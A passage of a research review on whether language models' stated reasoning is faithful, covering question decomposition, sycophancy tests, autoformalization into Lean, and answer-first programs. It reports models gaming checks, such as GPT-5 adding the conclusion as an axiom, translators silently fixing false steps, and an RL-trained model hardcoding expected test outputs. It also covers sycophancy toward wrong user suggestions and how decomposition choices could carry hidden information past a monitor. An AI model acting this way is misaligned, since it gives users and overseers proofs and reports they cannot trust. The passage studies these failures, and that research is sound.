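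When it updates the list, the model can also drop or reword subquestions, and it signals when it has enough information to answer. It is instructed to make each subquestion self-contained, so it should never write "the teacher" without explaining which teacher. An answering call that lacks the necessary context should return "Unknown".

Write u_k for the k-th subquestion, s_k for its answer, h_k for the subquestions and answers before it, and h for all of them. If the model handles one subquestion at a time, the probability of a series of steps and a final answer a is

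P(steps, a | q) = [Π_k P(u_k | q, h_k) · P(s_k | u_k)] · P(a | q, h)

Only the factor for the subanswers omits the question q. The last factor has the same form as in a chain of thought, so the structure of factored decomposition does not guarantee faithfulness. The recomposition prompt includes an instruction to treat the subanswers as correct and defer to them, but the model can still ignore it.

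Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared answering subquestions independently with answering them all in one context. In the single-context version, the model writes a subquestion, answers it, writes the next, and finally picks an answer choice, with the original question in view throughout. The factor for a subanswer becomes P(s_k | q, h_k, u_k). This comparison helps separate the effect of writing subquestions from the effect of isolating them.

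### Accuracy on 1,200 questions

The experiment used one Anthropic model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, and 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice sets. StrategyQA and HotpotQA, which the researchers cut down to its yes-or-no questions, require several facts per question. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. The baseline was few-shot prompting, in which the model receives worked examples but answers without written reasoning.

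| Questions | Few-shot | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 90.3% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Average | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |

Factored decomposition kept only a third of the gain that chains of thought brought over few-shot prompting, and with 1,200 questions, that 2.1-point lead over few-shot prompting could be due to chance. On OpenBookQA it did worse than answering without any reasoning. The prompts don't explain this, because Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose the 14 worked examples for factored decomposition first and then reused their questions for the other methods. Writing subquestions in one context barely lowered accuracy, so the loss seems to come from answering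 each subquestion in isolation, without the original question to show which details matter.

### What happens when a step is wrong or missing

To test whether the answers depended on the steps, the researchers had the same model insert a mistake into one step, rewrite everything after it, and answer again. One question was whether spiders can help eggplant farmers control parasites. When the mistake inserted into a subanswer was that spiders don't eat such pests, the final answer changed from yes to no.

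A corrupted step changed the answer in 9.6% of cases with a chain of thought, 28.7% with subquestions answered in one context and 33.6% with factored decomposition. Most of the increase came from the question-and-answer format, and answering the subquestions in separate contexts added only about five percentage points. The researchers judged that more than two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, so even under factored decomposition many false subanswers did not change the answer.

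If the answer changes, the altered text made a difference, but an unchanged answer can have several explanations. In one chain of thought about what happens to people who see a full moon, the corrupted step claimed that they turn into werewolves. A later step concluded that nothing special happens, and the model chose that answer. It had recovered from the mistake without acknowledging it, much as Barez and colleagues' model did with its hypotenuse, but its answer agreed with the last thing it wrote. A low score on this test can therefore reflect recovery from errors as well as a habit of ignoring the reasoning.

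In a second test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step and asked for an answer. If a model reaches its final answer after very little of its reasoning, the rest probably contributed nothing. A method scored higher the more often its early answers differed from its final ones, so a model that never needed its reasoning would score 0. Chains of thought scored 10.8, subquestions in one context 11.7 and factored decomposition 20.5.

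The separate contexts seem to matter here, and the format doesn't seem to. But some of the advantage may come from the recomposition prompt, which tells the model to trust the subanswers, while the other two prompts only ask for the most likely answer given the reasoning. Neither test can detect an influence on the steps themselves, because a biased subanswer may determine the final answer as firmly as an unbiased one.

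### A wrong suggestion from the user

The researchers tested for such influences by adding a sentence in which the user says they think a wrong option is correct. The researchers saw no case where the model's reasoning mentioned this suggestion, so if the model followed it, the stated reasoning left out a cause of the answer.

| Method | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | Accuracy that remains |
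|---|---|---|
| Few-shot | 16.6 points | 63.1% |
| Chain of thought | 21.3 points | 64.7% |
| Subquestions in one context | 29.1 points | 56.5% |
| Factored decomposition | 9.2 points | 72.6% |

The last column subtracts each loss from the average accuracy above. Factored decomposition was less accurate than a chain of thought on neutral questions, but more accurate when the user stated a wrong answer. Two of the four question sets offer only two choices per question, which probably affects the size of the losses, though every method was tested on the same questions.

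Most of the remaining 9.2-point loss must have come from the calls that could see the suggestion, in which the model either chose its subquestions or combined the subanswers. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these steps contributed.

Answering subquestions in one context did worst here, although its answers had depended more on the steps than chain-of-thought answers did when the researchers corrupted a step. These results are compatible because the model wrote its subanswers with the suggestion in its context, and if its final answer depends more on them, any bias in them is more likely to affect that answer.

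Another bias, making A the correct choice in every worked example, made little difference to any method that wrote out reasoning. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points for chains of thought and 2.8 for subquestions in one context, compared with 7.1 for few-shot prompting. It rose by 2.1 points for factored decomposition, which the researchers attributed to noise. They excluded questions whose correct answer was A, which removed about half of the questions in HotpotQA and StrategyQA.

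Radhakrishnan and colleagues put all these measures on a common scale and averaged them. By that average, answering the subquestions in one context ranks between the other two methods, but the researchers don't claim that any one measure matters most. Someone who worried mainly about users steering the model would rank answering in one context below an ordinary chain of thought.

They also discount one result that favours their method. On questions about philosophy, politics and language technology, where users first describe themselves and their views, 14.7% of answers under factored decomposition went against the user's view, compared with 4.7% for chains of thought. A model that ignored the user's description would go against the user's view 50% of the time. But the model's reasoning openly discussed the user's beliefs, so their influence was not hidden. Factored decomposition probably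 did better only because its subquestions left out too much about the user for the model to work out which answer would please them.

### Subquestions that fail

Missing context also caused problems on ordinary questions. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that was unanswerable without the original question, got no answer, and repeated the subquestion instead of correcting it.

At other times the subanswers supported more than one choice. One TruthfulQA question asks when people should watch out for vampires, and the choices include at night, in dark places, during the full moon, and never, because vampires aren't real. According to the subanswers, vampires don't exist, they are active at night, the phase of the moon affects them, and people should therefore watch out during a new moon. In the recomposition call, the model chose "in dark places", which no subanswer mentions. It may have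 associated a new moon with darkness, but the written steps don't include that inference. Even when such a choice is right, the reader doesn't learn why the model preferred it to the others that the subanswers supported.

### Returning the last subanswer

A system can avoid this by omitting the recomposition call. In *Decomposed Prompting*, Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write one subquestion at a time and name the component that should answer it. Each component is either a language model with its own prompt and examples or ordinary software, such as a search engine. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan" with a space, the system uses one component to split the name into words, another to find the first letter of each, and a third to join J and R. When the model signals that it has no more subquestions, the system returns the last answer, "J R", unchanged.

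The final answer is then always the answer to a written subquestion, which removes the factor P(a | q, h) from the formula. However, the model that writes the last subquestion still sees the original question and could word the subquestion to lead to a particular answer. Khot and colleagues wanted accuracy and the ability to repair one component without changing the rest, and they did not set out to measure faithfulness. Their design also allows a component to call the whole system again. For instance, to reverse a long list, the system splits it in half and reverses each half the same way, until the pieces are short enough for a chain of thought to handle reliably.

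*Iterated Decomposition*, a paper from Ought, relies mostly on a human developer to divide the task. The developer starts with a simple program of model calls, runs it on questions with known answers, and inspects the record of every call to find where wrong answers arose. For example, if the task is to describe the placebo used in a medical trial, the program may have picked the wrong section of the paper or misread the right one. The developer then improves the faulty step, often by splitting it further.

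Compared with programs that divided the work less, this raised accuracy on new test questions from 25% to 65% for describing placebos, from 53% to 70% for judging how well trial participants had kept to the treatment, and from 38% to 69% for questions about papers on language processing. Much of the gain came from helping the model deal with long documents. The results show that a developer can find and fix a fault in a particular step, which is harder when a model does everything in one call, but they do not measure whether each answer depended on the recorded steps. The developer also always had the correct answer to compare with, which a user with a new question would not have.

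### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment in full on a recent model. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests its own version of factored decomposition on three open models, using 100 questions that invite social stereotypes. In one, two women, one of whom uses a wheelchair, sit on a conference panel, and the model has to say which of them knew her material, although the context doesn't give enough information to tell.

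For each detail in a question, such as the wheelchair, the researchers measured how much changing it altered the model's answers and how often the model's explanations gave it as a reason. They then calculated the correlation between these two measures, which should be high if the explanations are faithful. They compared factored decomposition with their own method, which removes every detail that the model's first explanation did not give as a reason and then asks the question again in a new context.

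| Model | Ordinary prompt | Factored decomposition | Removal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.890 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.781 | 0.803 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.717 | 0.819 | 0.801 |

Factored decomposition improved the correlation for every model, but by much less than the margin of error. Another test measured how much an explanation helped a different model predict the answer to a slightly changed question. On this test, factored decomposition did a little better than the ordinary prompt for the two Qwen models and worse for Gemma. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's explanations seldom mentioned 12 of the details that strongly affected its answers. Removal halved that number, but factored decomposition did not reduce it.

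This is weaker support than the 2023 results gave, but it is not a failed replication, because Luo and colleagues did not test how factored decomposition responds to corrupted steps or to a user's suggestion. The type of question may also matter. A subquestion about when a band formed needs nothing from the original context, but one about the two panelists has to repeat what the context says about them and may well mention the wheelchair.

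*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* assumes that a model cannot simply ignore what is in its context. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4.1 for yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Including race and gender shifted the log-odds of a "yes" by 3.85 on average. When they asked the model to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them, its answers differed from its actual decisions without them by 9.24. The gap was 7.25 when they put a version without race and gender into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that version. Some of these instructions reduced the bias for or against particular groups, but they made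 the decisions less like those the model made without knowing race and gender.

A separate call worked better. GPT-4.1 received the verdict of a second copy that was given only the redacted case. It mostly adopted that verdict, and its answers were closer to its blind answers than with no intervention.

Christian and Mazor then used 60 disputes between two people, one of whom was the user. The copy read both sides without knowing which was the user's, and the model, which did know, gave the final answer, as in recomposition. GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 83% of cases when the copy sided with the user, but in only 76% when it sided with the other person. Some bias toward the user therefore remained, though much less than with instructions alone. The copy's verdict is part of the record, so a reader can at least see when the model overruled it.

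## Errors and bias in translating the question into formal language

A subquestion in English may leave out part of the original question, but a reader can see what is missing by comparing the two. A formula is harder to compare with the sentence it came from, and the solver can't make the comparison because it receives only the formula.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines what a correct translation would be. (Autoformalization is formalization by a program, today usually a language model.) Write η for the user's statement and ψ for the formula, with double brackets for the set of situations that each allows. The formula is correct if

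⟦ψ⟧ = ⟦η⟧

A solver can work out which situations the formula ψ allows, and it can often test whether two formulas are equivalent. But only the user knows which situations they had in mind, so no program can check whether ψ allows exactly those.

A formula is too weak if it allows situations that the user's statement rules out. Some conclusions that should follow from it then don't, as when LINC's translation left out that Harry was a person. If the formula instead rules out too much, it is too strong, and the solver may prove something that doesn't follow from what the user said. This error does more harm, because the user gets a definite answer with a valid proof.

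*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that ordinary language is ambiguous, so a sentence may not have a single correct formula.

A solver returns an error when it cannot read a formula, and weaker models write many such formulas. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, invalid formulas caused 60% to 80% of the errors of three small models. Most of GPT-4o's errors came from formulas that ran but gave the wrong answer, or from mistakes in reporting the solver's result. GPT-4o made fewer errors overall, but the solver could detect a smaller share of them.

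### Four kinds of error

*FormalRx* (2026) distinguishes 28 categories of translation error. For logic puzzles, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort them into four broad groups. One of the examples in their prompts says that the cat is blue and that anyone who is blue is nice, and asks whether the cat is nice. A translation of it could go wrong in these ways:

| Error | Example | Effect |
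|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | "Anyone who is nice is blue" | The solver can no longer prove that the cat is nice |
| Invented premise | "The cat is nice", added as a premise | The conclusion proves itself |
| Omitted premise or condition | "Everyone is nice", without the condition about being blue | A red dog is nice too |
| Contradiction | "The cat is blue" and "The cat is not blue" | The solver can prove anything, including that the cat is not nice |

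Other mistranslations confuse "some" with "all", "and" with "if … then", or one person with another. If no situation satisfies the premises, as with the contradictory equations in SatLM, any conclusion follows from them.

### One model translates and proves

Kim and colleagues tested whether models exploit such errors. They gave 303 logic problems to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from the similar Multi-LogiEval. The models had to translate each problem into Lean and prove the conclusion or its opposite. The premises become axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean compiles the code only if the statements are well formed and the proof is valid, but it doesn't check where the axioms came from.

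A model that can't find a proof could write an axiom that makes one possible. Kim and colleagues call this formalization gaming. Their definition covers any translation error that allows a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed, whether or not the model intended it.

In the one-pass version of the experiment, the model wrote the translation and the proof together, under one of three prompts. The baseline prompt let it choose its answer. Under the directed prompt, the model had to prove a particular answer or report failure, and each problem ran once with "True" and once with "False". The nudged prompt added that a literal translation might not be enough and left out the example of a model reporting failure. If the code didn't compile, the model received the error message and could try again, up to three attempts in total.

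Between 87% and 99% of the programs compiled. With the baseline prompt, the models answered "Uncertain" on 27% to 43% of the problems. When they answered True or False, they were right 94% to 98% of the time. When the prompt demanded an answer that didn't follow, the models usually reported failure. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of systematic gaming.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked the translations behind 124 wrong True or False answers and labeled 95 of them faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer unless the problem itself is faulty. Some problems were. In one FOLIO story, James both works and does not work in the lab, so a faithful translation can prove anything. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have missed some translation errors.

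The nudged prompt may have had some effect. The judge found unfaithful translations behind 34.7% of the wrong answers under that prompt, compared with 16.0% under the other two, though these percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

Another test relied less on the judge. If a model proves both "True" and "False" for the same problem, either the problem or at least one translation is faulty. On FOLIO, this happened with 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and prompt, but with no more than 4 after the researchers excluded 8 faulty problems. On Multi-LogiEval, it happened with 3 to 11 problems, partly because some questions were ambiguous.

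### Separating translation from proof

Writing the translation before attempting a proof does not necessarily prevent gaming. In the two-stage version, one call translated the premises and the conclusion and left a placeholder for the proof. A second call received this translation and the original problem, and was told to fill in the proof without changing anything else. Only the prompt enforced this rule, since the model wrote out the whole program again and could alter the translation. The researchers compared the two programs afterwards.

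GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues analysed 105 of these cases, and in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was general knowledge that the premises didn't state, in 13 it was made up, and in 12 it created a contradiction. On the many problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with added axioms averaged 2.06 proof attempts and the rest averaged 1.31, which suggests that it added axioms after failing to find a proof.

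DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors were in the original translation, so comparing the two programs couldn't reveal them.

Problem 177 from FOLIO shows the difference. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympic games. Proving the conclusion from that premise requires a rule that whoever won the most medals in the place where an event was held also won the most medals at that event.

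| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo` | `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic` |
| Conclusion | `WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics` | `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic` |
| Change at the proof stage | Added the conclusion as an axiom | None |
| Reported answer | Uncertain | True |

GPT-5 represented the place and the event separately, so it could not prove the conclusion. Instead of adding the missing rule, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Its program compiled, but it still answered "Uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise and the conclusion into the same formula, so its proof only repeated the premise. Its private reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". The official answer is True, so only DeepSeek-R1 gets credit. The judge detected GPT-5's added axiom but not the problem with DeepSeek-R1's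 translation.

Most people would take the premise to be about the Olympics, so DeepSeek-R1's reading is reasonable. But the model inferred the event from the place during translation, and the proof does not include that step.

Separating the stages also lowered accuracy:

| Problems | Model | Accuracy, one pass | Accuracy, two stages | True/False answers right, one pass | True/False answers right, two stages |
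|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | GPT-5 | 85.3% | 69.9% | 93.8% | 70.5% |
| FOLIO | DeepSeek-R1 | 86.6% | 76.4% | 93.9% | 78.2% |
| Multi-LogiEval | GPT-5 | 72.2% | 59.1% | 98.2% | 90.9% |
| Multi-LogiEval | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.5% | 65.7% | 96.7% | 82.8% |

These figures include only programs that compiled, and fewer did so with two stages, so the full loss is larger.

The prompts may explain part of this. The baseline prompt included an example whose right answer was "Uncertain". The proof-stage prompt included an instruction to supply a valid proof and only one example, in which the proof succeeded. With two stages, GPT-5 gave 111 wrong True or False answers on FOLIO, 90 of them on problems whose right answer was "Uncertain". In one pass, it made only 13 such errors. Kim and colleagues point out that the proof stage couldn't send a bad translation back, which may have encouraged the model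 to patch it with an axiom.

The study covers two models and a few hundred problems, and some of its conclusions rest on very few cases. Correct answers may also hide bad translations, as in problem 177.

### When repair changes the meaning

Logic-LM and many later systems return error messages to the model so that it can fix its formula. These messages help the model write a formula that the solver or compiler will accept, but the new formula may no longer match what the user said.

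Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested LeanSide, a system for mathematics students, in a university linear algebra course. Students write proofs in their own words, and the system translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it, and shows the student an English version of the Lean statement. A green mark means that Lean has verified the step.

Experts compared the students' steps with the translations. They judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). The system was therefore much less reliable at translating incorrect steps, which were the ones it was supposed to catch.

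In 12 of these 40 cases, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean rejects such a product as ill-formed before any attempt at a proof. The system kept revising the statement until it compiled, which corrected the student's mistake, even though it had been instructed to preserve mistakes. The student could then get a green mark for a step they hadn't written. In other cases, the student's step was vague and the system turned it into a stronger claim.

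Training can have the same effect. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct solutions to math problems and had a model alter each one to make it false. They gave both versions to eight translators, and a theorem prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If a false step became a provable statement, the translator had silently corrected it.

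The eight translators were four small models trained to write Lean and four general models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. All the specialized models often corrected false steps. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, corrected false ones the most on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. The general models silently corrected fewer steps.

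One example involves a number x for which 3^x = 5. A specialized model called Kimina declared x a real number in the correct version of the step but a natural number in the false version. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the premises were contradictory and the false conclusion followed from them.

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the effect of Lean's error messages by having GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks with and without them. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled and scored at least 9 out of 10 in each of two separate calls to language-model judges.

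| | Compiled | Accepted as faithful | Compiled but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages from Lean | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With messages from Lean | 203 | 127 | 76 |

Lean's messages nearly tripled the number of faithful translations. But the judges rejected 37% of the translations that compiled, up from 17%, so successful compilation became weaker evidence of a good translation. Across all the versions that used Lean's messages, the judges accepted 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably need more steps, so this drop doesn't prove that repair caused the errors, though it suggests that a user should be suspicious of a formula that took many attempts.

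### Translating back and translating again

A user who can't read Lean or logic can ask for an English version of the formula, but *FormalRx* warns that translating it back can make a wrong formula appear to match the original text. This could happen if the model writes what someone probably meant instead of what the formula states. LeanSide reduces the risk by not showing the student's proof to the model that writes the English version.

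When 23 students checked translations with this design, their judgments matched the experts' on 87% of faithful steps and 83% of unfaithful ones. Some students found their own mistakes by noticing that the verified statement differed from what they had written. But in three cases students overlooked an unfaithful translation, usually because it had a green mark and they were looking at the steps with error messages. LeanSide prompts students to confirm every translation before they submit their work, and they usually left this until the end.

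A program can do part of the check. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a statement into logic, back into English, and into logic again, then uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. On a separate measure of whether the texts implied each other, rules that failed the test changed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as rules that passed.

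A round trip can still miss a mistake that each translation preserves. Suppose the formula for the bakery problem wrongly subtracts the returned loaves. An accurate English version would say that the returned loaves are subtracted, and an accurate translation of that sentence would produce the same wrong formula. The test works best when a statement is hard to translate and its meaning shifts from one translation to the next.

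Another approach is to translate the original several times and compare the results. This would expose some of the errors that Kim and colleagues found. In one run, a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about at least one person, and in another as a statement about everyone. But independent translations can share a mistake, especially if they come from the same model.

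Checking whether two formulas are equivalent is also hard. Zhang and colleagues took 183 pairs of accepted translations of the same textbook statements and tried to prove in Lean that each translation implied the other. They succeeded for 113 pairs. The other 70 may also have been equivalent, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. In logic puzzles, the model makes up its own predicates, so someone has to decide whether `WonMostMedalsInLocation` in one translation means the same as `wonMostMedals` in the other before a solver can compare them.

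FaithformBench tests a translator rather than an individual translation. It detects true steps that become false and false steps that become true, but it misses other changes in meaning. Cornish and colleagues describe a translator that turns every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1, which would get a perfect score while discarding nearly all of the steps' content.

### Judges, reviewers and fixed vocabularies

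A model judge can compare the original sentence with the formula, which a solver can't do. It is good at finding obvious inventions, such as a conclusion added as an axiom, but less reliable at catching small changes in wording. Kim and colleagues describe a problem in which DeepSeek-R1 translated the question's phrase "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge missed the error. The researchers checked 50 of the judge's decisions by hand and found six missed errors and some false alarms about formulas that were logically equivalent to the original.

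Zhang and colleagues had better results with their two judges. The rule's verdict matched that of the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 translations by Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that the rule accepted. The judges rejected seven translations that compiled, but the reviewers considered only four of those unfaithful.

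False alarms become a larger problem as translators improve. Suppose a share e of a system's compiling translations is wrong, and the judge misses a share m of the wrong ones and rejects a share f of the good ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose a check misses 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors, but if only 1% are wrong, that share falls to 8%.

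Something similar happened when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 83% of the statements from each, compared with 21% from GPT-5.2 itself without tools. It rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling translations, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found translation errors in only four of them. That review is weakened by Claude Opus 5.5 partly judging its own work. However, Lean proved that nine pairs of translations were equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded the two members of each pair differently, so some of its grades were inconsistent.

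The results suggest that newer models make far fewer translation errors on this kind of material. They don't give an overall error rate, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

People also disagree about translations. On 69 rejected translations by Aristotle and GPT-5.2, each pair of human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time. Lean later confirmed two errors that the majority had missed, including a missing condition that made the statement false. Human review is also slow and expensive.

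A fixed vocabulary leaves reviewers fewer choices to check. In the tax experiment by Jurayj and colleagues, for example, the model had to describe each case in the terms of the handmade rules. If the system accepts only those terms and rules, a model cannot invent a convenient predicate or rewrite a rule, but it can still choose the wrong term or enter the wrong fact.

Terms in the formal language may also have unexpected meanings. Mathlib, a large library of mathematics for Lean, defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. According to one textbook statement in Zhang and colleagues' test, a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The set containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions under Mathlib's definition but doesn't contain the identity matrix. The Lean version is therefore false,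 although every word in it seems to match the original. The two model judges gave it 6 and 10 out of 10, and the three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

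## Unstated reasoning in the choice of steps

Even when every formula matches its sentence, the step writer has still decided which sentences to translate, which subquestions to ask or which calculation to run. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers, and the model has these facts:

1. The shop refunds purchases within 30 days.
2. It does not refund sale items.
3. The customer bought a coat 10 days ago.
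4. The coat was a sale item.

If the model selects only facts 1 and 3, it concludes that the shop owes a refund. Both facts are true and the conclusion follows from them, but the answer is wrong. The written steps don't explain why the model left out the other two facts.

These steps would count as a valid trace under Creswell and Shanahan's definition, which doesn't require the selection to include every relevant fact. Their value function may not help much either. The bad steps in its training data contained a random sentence, so it got little training in detecting a missing exception.

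LINC's omissions were less dangerous, since at worst they made an answer Uncertain. The coat doesn't get this protection because the four facts, taken literally, contradict each other. People read the first as a rule with exceptions. A translator could write the exception into the rule:

∀x (BoughtWithin30Days(x) ∧ ¬SaleItem(x) → Refundable(x))

A solver that receives only this rule and the purchase date returns Uncertain because it can't show that the coat was not a sale item. But this works only if the translator already knows about the exception, and many questions depend on weighing evidence that nobody can turn into strict rules.

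### Search, answer-first steps and hidden information

The model may have selected facts 1 and 3 because it looked for a short route to an answer and stopped when it found one. This kind of search is innocent, and how the model chose its facts often doesn't matter, just as a reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how anybody found it. It matters more when something the model didn't select could overturn the conclusion, as with the coat.

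The model may instead have settled on "yes" first, perhaps because the customer sounded certain, and then picked facts that lead to that answer. With a deterministic executor, the model doesn't need a hidden message to do this. It only has to find steps z for which E(z) is the answer it already chose, and it can easily predict what a short program will return. The formula for designs that are faithful by construction still holds, because the preference for "yes" is part of P(z | q), the probability of writing those steps.

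If another model call draws the conclusion, the choice of steps can also convey information that the steps don't state. Suppose a question has n equally acceptable decompositions. Write M for the one the model chooses and X for whatever the choice might reveal, such as the answer that the user prefers. Then

I(X; M) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ n

The left side is the information that the choice carries about X, and H(M) is the uncertainty about which decomposition the model will choose. A choice among eight decompositions can carry at most 3 bits, which is enough to identify one of eight answers. Two decompositions are enough to convey the answer to a yes-or-no question. Five subquestions that could come in any order have 120 possible arrangements, so their order can carry up to about 6.9 bits.

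This is an upper limit, because the later call would also have to tell the decompositions apart and respond to the difference. If an interpreter runs the decompositions instead and they all return the same result, none of this information reaches the answer. A system can lower the limit by putting selected facts in a fixed order. Amonkar and colleagues cite a finding that training against a monitor of a model's reasoning can lead the model to misbehave in less visible ways.

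### Programs written after the answer

The clearest evidence on answer-first programs comes from the same study of scheduling, planning and logic problems. In 77% of the 2,000 attempts, the private working contained a complete answer before the model wrote its program, but most programs then computed the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 used the earlier answer in some way: 47 printed it, 88 had some of its decisions written into the code, and 28 searched in an order chosen to find it.

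Amonkar and colleagues compared what happened when the answer in the private working was wrong:

| Program | Cases | Correct despite the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the earlier answer | 19 | 0 |
| Has some of its decisions written in | 13 | 1 |
| Searches in an order that favors it | 2 | 2 |
| Searches independently | 84 | 27 |

Two cases are too few to show that a favored order is safe, but there is reason to expect it to be safe when the program checks every constraint, because the order then only determines which valid solution the program finds first. A program that leaves out a constraint, like the coat program without the rule about sale items, can return an invalid solution if the order puts it first.

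Of the 84 independent programs, 37 printed the same wrong answer as the private working. The model may have misread the problem once and carried the misreading into both the working and the program. The judge that labelled the programs may also have missed some subtle borrowing from the working.

Training can encourage answer-first programs too. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small model trained by reinforcement learning to write code that passed visible tests. The model often used a lookup table of the expected outputs, while its reasoning contained only generic remarks about debugging. In this case the code was more informative than the reasoning, because anyone who read it could see the table.

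Some researchers look for early answers in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used activations to predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to reverse the decision, the model's behavior flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and its reasoning often justified the new decision. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically settle on an answer well before their reasoning ends, often in a single step, and that the remaining steps don't change the answer's probability.

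In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), by contrast, models stopped after the first step could give the right answer in fewer than 5% of the cases they eventually got right. Both results can be true if a model works out the answer partway through and then keeps writing. Deciding whether to call a tool may also take less reasoning than solving a problem. None of these three studies tested programs, but a model that settles on an answer partway through its private reasoning has that answer before it writes the program.

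### Sound steps from a one-sided choice

In their 2023 experiment on factored decomposition, Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured bias only in the final answers, so the results do not show whether a user's wrong suggestion affected the choice of subquestions or the combining of their answers. They could have tested each stage separately by showing the suggestion to only one at a time. They report that the model often asked about each answer choice in turn, as the worked examples did, which probably left less room for a one-sided list of subquestions.

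Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, examined the stages of a related task separately. They created small collections of documents about fictional people and events, which models could search and read before answering. In some runs, the user named a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. The table shows how this changed the results, in percentage points. Counter-evidence means documents that support the correct answer.

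| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in runs that found counter-evidence | Drop in runs that opened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models' searches missed the counter-evidence, while Qwen3-Next often found it but didn't open it. GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 opened it about as often as before but still gave more wrong answers, which resembles bias in recomposition. Three larger Claude models showed no detectable effect. Where the bias enters differs so much between models that one can't infer where it entered for the model in the 2023 experiment.

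The search tool matched keywords, so a query that repeated the suggested name would bring up documents containing it. The GPT models may therefore have repeated the user's words without any bias toward evidence for the name. The effect on the answer is the same either way, but an instruction to be impartial might not stop this repetition.

Models also choose one-sided tests of their own ideas. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a classic psychology experiment in which someone receives three numbers, such as 2, 4, 6, and has to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples and hearing whether each one fits. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the model guesses "even numbers that go up by two", every triple that fits its guess, such as 8, 10, 12, will get a truthful "yes", so testing only those triples will never expose the mistake. Across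 eleven model settings, those that proposed more triples contradicting their own guess tended to find the rule more often.

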